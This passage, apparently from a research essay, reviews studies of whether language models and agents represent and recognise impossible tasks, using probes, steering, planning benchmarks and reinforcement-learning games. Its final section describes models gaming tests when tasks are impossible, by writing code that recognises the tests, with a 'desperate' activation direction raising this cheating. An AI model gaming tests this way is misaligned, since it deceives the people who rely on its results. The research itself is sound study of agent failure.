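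A stricter test would add random vectors of the same size, ask people whether the events in the new text could happen, and compare only texts with equal surprisal. A tester could also intervene while the model reads sentences where relatedness is misleading. If strengthening the modal signal makes the model prefer "guest" to "medication" without changing its preferences between two endings that are both possible, the signal can influence predictions but is normally too weak to outweigh relatedness.

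### New topics, negation and the model's own actions

The vectors meet part of Evans's generality constraint. They come from sentences about physical actions like baking and washing, but also generalize to sentences about biology and to sentences in which laptops buy teachers.

These findings may not carry over to logical impossibility. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used a different method to study contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3 4B, a later model from Google. The 85 test sentences covered 17 cases, such as a shape that is both a square and a circle, with one coherent and four incoherent versions of each. When tested on cases left out of their training, probes separated coherent from incoherent sentences with 79 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two groups. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences scored about 50 per cent.

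The model's own answers were worse than the probe's. It called 58 of the 85 sentences paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones, and when Lee reduced its answers to "coherent" or "not coherent", they scored 67 per cent. This resembles the gap between outputs and activations in the earlier studies. Lee doesn't claim to have found a concept of impossibility. Lee wrote all the coherent sentences as controls, so the probe may have detected some other difference in how the sentences were written.

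Negation and embedding would test recombination more directly. The studies of modal difference vectors used simple statements, so they can't show whether a vector responds to the whole meaning or just to an odd combination of words. A tester could compare these sentences:

| Sentence | Is the event inside it possible? | Could the whole sentence be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone baked a cake inside a freezer. | No | No |
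| Nobody baked a cake inside a freezer. | No | Yes |
| Maria dreamed that someone baked a cake inside a freezer. | No | Yes |
| Maria proved that someone baked a cake inside a freezer. | No | No |

A detector for odd word combinations would respond the same way to all four sentences. A model with a reusable representation of impossibility should represent the baking as impossible in every sentence but treat the second and third sentences as possibly true. Because the model can represent both facts at once, the tester should search more than one position and layer.

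Testing whether a model represents an action as impossible for itself takes a further step. Sending an email is an ordinary event, but an agent with no email tool can't do it. A vector built from sentences about what "someone" did might mark the task as possible whether or not the agent has the tool. A tester could give an agent the same request with and without the tool and check whether the activations shift along the vector. The tester would also need a control that removes an irrelevant tool instead.

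### One representation with several uses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which offers a way to look for wider use. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation averages across a thousand prompts, so it picks out a general readiness to use a word rather than the word's role in one sentence. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

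The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activation patterns that combine a few of these directions. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is close to what Evans had in mind, since the same representation of France contributes to several different thoughts. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

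The same method could test how a model represents impossibility, although such a representation may be harder to reuse than one of a country. The method exchanges the strengths of two words' directions and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If "impossible" and "unlikely" are each a single token, a tester could exchange the strengths of their directions while the model considers a plan, then ask it whether more attempts would help, how much to bet on success, and whether to look for another approach. The questions should avoid both words, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. If the exchange changed all three answers as predicted, and exchanging two unrelated words didn't, that would be evidence that the model uses one representation of impossibility for several purposes.

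## Whether language-model agents recognise tasks that cannot be done

Knowing what a freezer does is enough to see that it won't bake a cake. To recognise that its own task is impossible, an agent must also keep track of which actions it has, what each requires and what state it is in. Researchers have tested this by giving agents impossible tasks and an explicit way to report that a task is impossible.

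### Unsolvable planning tasks

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, wrote 50 planning tasks in five domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The model reads each task in ordinary English. A program uses a formal description, hidden from the model, to check every action and determine whether any plan exists. Ten of the tasks have no solution, and the researchers made these by slightly changing solvable ones. In one, they removed the only truck in the destination city. In another, a robot that has to carry balls starts with neither gripper free and no ball in hand, so it can never pick one up.

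The models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google. Each model attempted every task in nine ways. Six were prompting methods in which the model had to write a complete plan or answer "unsolvable". The other three were agent designs that acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any point, but failed the episode at the first illegal action. In all nine, the instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

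| Unsolvable tasks | Episodes | Correctly declared unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, blocked grippers | 24 | 13 (54%) |
| Whole plan, the other nine tasks | 216 | 9 (4%) |
| One step at a time, all ten tasks | 120 | 10 (8%) |
| Total | 360 | 32 (9%) |

On solvable tasks, the models wrongly declared that no plan existed in only 1 of 1,440 episodes, even though they failed most of those tasks. If they answered "unsolvable" whenever they were likely to fail, we would expect many more of these errors. Declarations were 128 times as frequent on unsolvable tasks as on solvable ones, so a declaration was good evidence that a task was unsolvable. The absence of a declaration revealed little about whether a task could be solved.

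The concentration on one task suggests that the models may be noticing only that a necessary first step is blocked, a local cue like a Sokoban box in a corner. With both grippers blocked, the robot can't take the first step of any plan, and this is clear from the description of the starting position. The missing truck matters only at the last stage of a delivery. Testers could check this explanation by placing the same kind of obstacle at different points in otherwise similar plans.

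The agents that acted one step at a time had little chance to discover they were stuck. About nine in ten of their misses ended in an illegal action, which closed the episode. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately made illegal actions end the episode, because such actions can do damage in real systems. A tester who wants to know whether agents learn from failure should let an illegal action return an error and the episode continue.

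The researchers chose these four models because they don't reason at length before answering. All four are several generations behind the strongest current models. The researchers also cite earlier work in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking tasks. Neither figure is a good guide to what the best models would do now.

### Tasks with a missing tool

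In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks that are impossible because the agent lacks a tool it needs. They had three strong models carry out tasks from four existing benchmarks and recorded which tools each successful run used. If all three models used the same tool for a task, they removed that tool. This gave 1,036 tasks.

A tool that three agents all used may still have a substitute that none of them tried, so the task may still be possible without it. To check, two people looked for ways to do 283 of the tasks with the remaining tools. They confirmed that 94.7 per cent were impossible.

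The main measure is the false-continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which an agent carries on instead of stopping. Every model had instructions to judge before starting whether the task was feasible, and to give a stop signal if a required tool was missing. The table shows six of the nine models. The averages give each benchmark equal weight.

| Model | False-continue rate | Range across benchmarks | Success on the original tasks |
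|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 13.0–35.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.2–31.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 25.8–67.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 28.8–93.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 29.4–99.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 49.7–97.2% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.5 is much closer to today's best models than GPT-4o is, although OpenAI has since released stronger models. It still carried on with nearly a quarter of the impossible tasks after being explicitly told to check.

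Cheng and colleagues take GPT-5.5's low false-continue rate as a sign that it distinguishes possible tasks from impossible ones better than the other models do. But the two models with the lowest false-continue rates also have the lowest success rates, which we would also see if they simply stopped more readily on every task. An agent that always stopped would have a false-continue rate of zero. The success rate can't show which explanation is right, because it counts wrong refusals and failed attempts together. A tester needs to measure the share of feasible tasks that each model refuses under the same instructions.

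The same caution applies to their most striking result, that the average false-continue rate fell as low as 2.6 per cent when one model planned and another carried out the plan. Changing the planner mattered much more than changing the executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task requires before execution starts, which exposes the missing tool early. If this plausible explanation is right, many single agents fail because they never compare the capabilities required with the tools available, rather than because they are unable to.

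Ability at the original tasks hardly predicts which models stop when a task is impossible. Qwen3.5-9B completes about as many of the original tasks as its much larger relative but continues far more often on the impossible ones. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family stop more reliably, but in the Llama 3.1 family the 405-billion-parameter model does worse than the 70-billion one because it tends to offer partial answers and alternatives. Letting a model reason first lowered the rate of continuing by 14.6 percentage points in two Qwen models and raised it by 4.7 in the largest. Cheng and colleagues conclude that how each family was trained matters more than size. Trained habits of refusing or persisting would explain that pattern well, and such habits are value-like in the everyday sense.

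The researchers also claim that models sometimes completed the impossible tasks correctly, probably by remembering answers from public benchmarks. The paper reports that GPT-5.5 "correctly completed" 223 impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B 678, but these are exactly the numbers of tasks on which the two models failed to stop. That would mean every run that continued also succeeded, yet elsewhere the paper measures how many tokens such runs use before they fail. The counts probably include every failure to stop, whether or not the answer was correct. In 91 of 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, the model had given a final answer without calling any required tool, which it could have done either by remembering the answer or by making one up.

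### Detecting a problem and saying so

A model that attempts an impossible task may not have detected that the task is impossible, or it may have detected this and carried on anyway. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for this difference in the activations of seven open-weight models. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by deleting necessary information or adding a contradiction. In one variant, the model had to count the possible number plates with two different letters, but the two letters also had to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the contradiction and calculated an answer by multiplication.

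The researchers trained two linear probes on activations sampled throughout each response. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The "verbalisation" probe predicts whether the response treats the problem as solvable, as judged by another language model. For the number plates, the knowledge probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalisation probe predicted that the response treated it as solvable.

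Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The knowledge probes scored from 0.655 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.872 for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, and the verbalisation probes scored from 0.831 to 0.937. The cosine between the knowledge and verbalisation directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, so the two kinds of probe use overlapping but different information.

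The evidence does not fully justify calling the first direction "knowledge". The probe learned to predict a fact about the problem, and it may do so from traces of the editing, such as an odd final clause. A probe trained on the text alone would show how much of the score such traces explain. One prompt, used only with unsolvable problems, also said that the problem was very probably unsolvable and gave possible reasons. If the probe's training data included responses to that prompt, the probe could partly succeed by detecting the prompt. The data seems to have included them, because unsolvable variants make up 78 per cent of the problems but 81 per cent of the training data.

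#### What prompts change

Telling the models that a problem might be unsolvable made them say so more often, with few false alarms on solvable problems. Xiros and colleagues then checked which probe's output had changed on the unsolvable problems. With a prompt that called unsolvability "highly likely", only the verbalisation probe's output changed in 55.2 per cent of cases in Gemma 4 31B, and only the knowledge probe's output changed in 8.4 per cent. The gap was smaller in most of the other models but usually in the same direction. They conclude that prompts mostly change what a model says about solvability, not its underlying knowledge.

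Some of this result follows from how the probes were trained. The knowledge label for a problem is the same under every prompt, so a probe trained on several prompts learns to ignore the prompt. The verbalisation label, however, changes whenever the prompt changes the answer. We would therefore expect the knowledge probe to flip less often than the verbalisation probe even if the network had no stable record of solvability. A better test would be to train the knowledge probe on the neutral prompt only and then apply it to the others.

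The order in which the signals appear is more persuasive. In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe beat chance from the start of the written reasoning, and its accuracy stayed fairly level. The verbalisation probe was less accurate than the knowledge probe at first but overtook it as the model approached an answer. The early signal can't come from a conclusion the model has already written down.

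#### What steering changes

Xiros and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the activations at various strengths while the models were writing. In Qwen3-4B, adding either direction made the model abandon problems it could otherwise solve. Without steering, it declared about 1 per cent of solvable problems unsolvable. Strong steering along the verbalisation direction, or along both directions combined, raised this to 60 to 80 per cent.

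The researchers reduced this damage by steering only at points in the response where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem. The model then described unsolvable problems as unsolvable more often, and still answered most of the solvable ones. The combined direction worked best in Qwen3-4B, and the knowledge direction alone worked best in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Because the researchers' rule connects the knowledge signal to the model's behaviour, the improvement shows that an outside observer can use the signal, but not that the model was using it.

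In Gemma and Llama, the same edits shifted the activations as intended but had no measurable effect on how often the models declared a problem unsolvable. Xiros and colleagues accept that the two directions don't drive this behaviour in those models. They also describe earlier work by Sanyal and colleagues, who steered models along a direction for believed solvability and found that the final answers didn't change. If a concept must both recombine and play a causal role, the evidence from Gemma and Llama fails the causal requirement, at least for the directions that the probes found.

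Even in Qwen3-4B, the effect of the knowledge direction may come from its overlap with the verbalisation direction. Their cosine is 0.473, so steering along the first also moves the model nearly half as far along the second. A tester could remove the overlap before steering, as with the "sealed" vector and value. If the model still declared problems unsolvable, the effect wouldn't depend on pushing it along the verbalisation direction. For recombination, a probe trained only on problems with missing information should also detect contradictions. Detecting that an agent was missing a tool would be stronger evidence. Comparing the knowledge direction with the modal difference vectors would show whether a model represents unsolvable problems and impossible events in similar ways.

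### Impossible, or too hard?

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use "unsolvable" differently in *Stop Before You Fail*. Their questions come mainly from mathematics competitions, and all have correct answers. They call a question unsolvable if the model they are testing eventually gets it wrong. In the terms used earlier, such a question is out of reach under the model's current policy, but a better policy could answer it.

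Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of four reasoning models at the last token of each question, before reasoning began. Linear classifiers used these activations to predict whether the final answer would be right, with an accuracy of 96.7 to 98.9 per cent. But the researchers mixed questions from competitions of very different difficulty and split them at random, so a classifier could do well by recognising hard questions, or even which competition a question came from. They acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. Among the questions a model answered correctly, those nearer to the classifier's boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens. This gradual variation fits difficulty better than solvability, since a problem either has a solution or doesn't.

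The researchers used the classifier to cut the model's reasoning short. Whenever the classifier predicted failure, the software made the response begin with a statement that the question was beyond the model's capability, followed by a brief outline of an approach. This saved many tokens on questions that the model would have got wrong, and reduced accuracy only slightly on the others. By their measure, responses to at least 96.9 per cent of the questions the models couldn't answer now included such a statement, but the researchers had written it themselves. When they only invited the models to state that a question was too hard, the responses never did so, although the models' activations contained the information that predicted failure.

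#### Separating the task from the run

A failure predictor can also score well overall by recognising which tasks are hard, without detecting which runs are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates this with two software repairs that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times at the first and once at the second. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9, without looking at what the agent does, would score well overall but could not distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same repair.

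There are 10 failures and 10 successes, so there are 100 ways to pair a failure with a success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half. In the last pair, the ranking is wrong. The score is

$$\frac{81+\tfrac12\times18+0}{100}=0.90$$

Within either task, the predictor scores exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

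Real data show the same pattern. In a collection of about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor that used only the agent's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations of two open models, each of which had attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. Within tasks, the probes averaged 0.509 and 0.513 over the first ten turns. For one of the models, the data were enough to rule out an early signal above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

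Failures became more predictable as runs went on. In a fixed set of coding runs, the score of a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Weaker agents' failures were also easier to predict. Across 17 models, the within-task score was 0.832 for the weakest and no better than guessing for the two strongest, so a method developed on a weak agent may not work on a strong one.

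This comparison cannot be made for an impossible task, because every run fails. The tester can instead compare each impossible task with its solvable original, as with Sokoban boards from the same layout. Both the mathematics variants and the missing-tool tasks have such originals. The score should be the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the impossible version as less solvable. A contradiction or a missing tool may also make a task look harder, so the set needs a third version of each task that is equally hard but can still be done.

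### How many failures should it take?

Many agents can discover that something is impossible only by trying it. For example, a tool may fail once because it jammed, or repeatedly because it is broken. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text game that lets researchers calculate how quickly an agent should change its mind.

An agent stands before a locked chest with a key and a hammer. Normally, the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never does. Sometimes the lock has changed, in which case the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt looks the same either way. If a share $v$ of locks have changed, then after $k$ failures of the key an ideal observer believes that this lock has changed with probability

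$$\pi(k)=\frac{v}{v+(1-v)\,0.2^{k}}$$

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. With $v=0.05$, one failure raises the belief from 5 per cent to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2}\approx0.21$$

A second failure raises it to 0.57 and a third to 0.87.

Suppose the agent has only one attempt left. The key opens the chest with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. The hammer is the better choice when

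$$\pi>0.8(1-\pi),\quad\text{that is,}\quad \pi>\frac{0.8}{1.8}\approx0.44$$

So the agent should try the key twice and pick up the hammer if both attempts fail. If 30 per cent of locks have changed, it should pick up the hammer after one failure, because its belief that the lock has changed is already 0.68.

#### What trained models do

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a program that switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$. They then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The table shows how much probability the models put on the hammer compared with the key.

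| Share of locks that change | Failures of the key | Ideal belief | Better choice | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models matched the ideal belief closely. They also gave up sooner on less reliable tools, which a plain count of failures, like the one in the zebrafish's astrocytes, would not achieve by itself. Reinforcement learning then pushed them towards the better choice in each case. Their choices became more decisive and no longer matched the belief, because the reward depends on choosing well, not on having accurate probabilities.

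This game can't separate a belief that the key is useless from a low estimate of what the key will earn. The chance of success with the key is $0.8(1-\pi)$, so either quantity determines the other. A small change would separate the belief from the choice. Suppose the hammer opens a changed lock only half of the time, and the agent knows this. Switching now pays only when

$$0.5\,\pi>0.8(1-\pi),\quad\text{that is,}\quad \pi>\frac{0.8}{1.3}\approx0.62$$

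After two failures, the belief that the lock has changed is still 0.57, but the key is now the better choice. A probe for "the lock has changed" should give the same reading in both versions of the game even though the agent acts differently.

#### Why agents may never learn to stop

The researchers then made the switch rarer in the original training games. At the highest frequency in this experiment, the program switched in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, and 21 of 30 runs of reinforcement learning learned to switch. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability that the models had put on the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

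This follows from the training algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a run would learn to switch by counting the groups in which at least one attempt was likely to switch and win. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before.

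In most runs, the model learned to switch for either all nine tested rules or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something like "if the usual tool keeps failing, use the other one", and applied it to a rule for which switching had never earned a reward. This is a modest form of recombination, although all the rules shared the same format and the models' original games had included the switch for each rule.

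The same reasoning suggests why language-model agents are so reluctant to declare a task impossible. If training never rewards such a declaration, every attempt at an impossible task scores the same and teaches nothing, while solvable tasks keep rewarding persistence. Suppose training does reward it, and the agent correctly declares a task impossible in 1 per cent of attempts. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one does so is

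$$1-0.99^{8}\approx0.077$$

If the figure of 35 carried over, the agent would need about 450 groups on impossible tasks to have a 50% chance of learning the behaviour. The figure almost certainly wouldn't carry over exactly, since changing the model or the training method moved the threshold even within this game. The developers of the largest models don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check how often it includes impossible tasks.

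Another approach is to label dead ends directly. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on whole search trees, including failed branches, with a marker at each dead end. When solving a new problem, the model proposes several next steps, marks the dead ends, and expands the rest until it reaches the goal or runs out of branches. Kim and colleagues list identifying unsolvable problems among the abilities that emerged.

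Running out of branches shows that a problem is impossible only if the search tree contains every option. In that setup, the model explores at most five next moves from each position. The Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, can have 36 first moves. An empty search would therefore show only that the moves the model selected fail, not that every move does.

### Failing, and then cheating

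An agent that can't complete a task honestly may cheat. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No program can both follow the instructions and pass the tests, so a model that passes must have violated the instructions, for example by writing code that recognises the tests.

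Cheating doesn't show whether a model has recognised that the tests contradict the instructions. A model that knew no honest solution exists would have more reason to cheat than one still looking for one. Another model could arrive at the same code by fixing one error message after another, without ever comparing the tests with the instructions. The two would differ on a later task that requires recognising the contradiction, such as advising a colleague whether to keep working on the program or correct the tests.

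In an April 2026 study of emotion concepts, Anthropic found a direction inside one of its Claude models that corresponds to "desperate". On coding tasks with requirements the model could not meet, activity along this direction rose as attempts failed, and strengthening it made the model more likely to cheat. So this direction has a causal role, unlike the solvability directions in Gemma and Llama.

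The findings on the "desperate" direction fit a response to repeated failure at least as well as a representation of impossibility. People become desperate about urgent tasks that are possible, and can be calm about impossible ones. The direction also made the model more willing to pass the tests by other means, whereas an agent that concluded that no solution exists should stop looking for one and report the problem. Another part of the network may represent the impossibility and contribute to desperation, but a count of failures would be enough to explain the rise over successive failures.

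Testers could distinguish a representation of impossibility from a response to failure by varying the evidence of impossibility and the number of failures independently. In one condition, the model learns before its first attempt that the tests contradict the instructions, so it has good evidence that the task is impossible but has not yet failed. In the other, the task is possible, but the model fails several times because of a test server it knows is unreliable. A representation of impossibility should be strong in the first condition and weak in the second, while a response to failure should show the opposite pattern.
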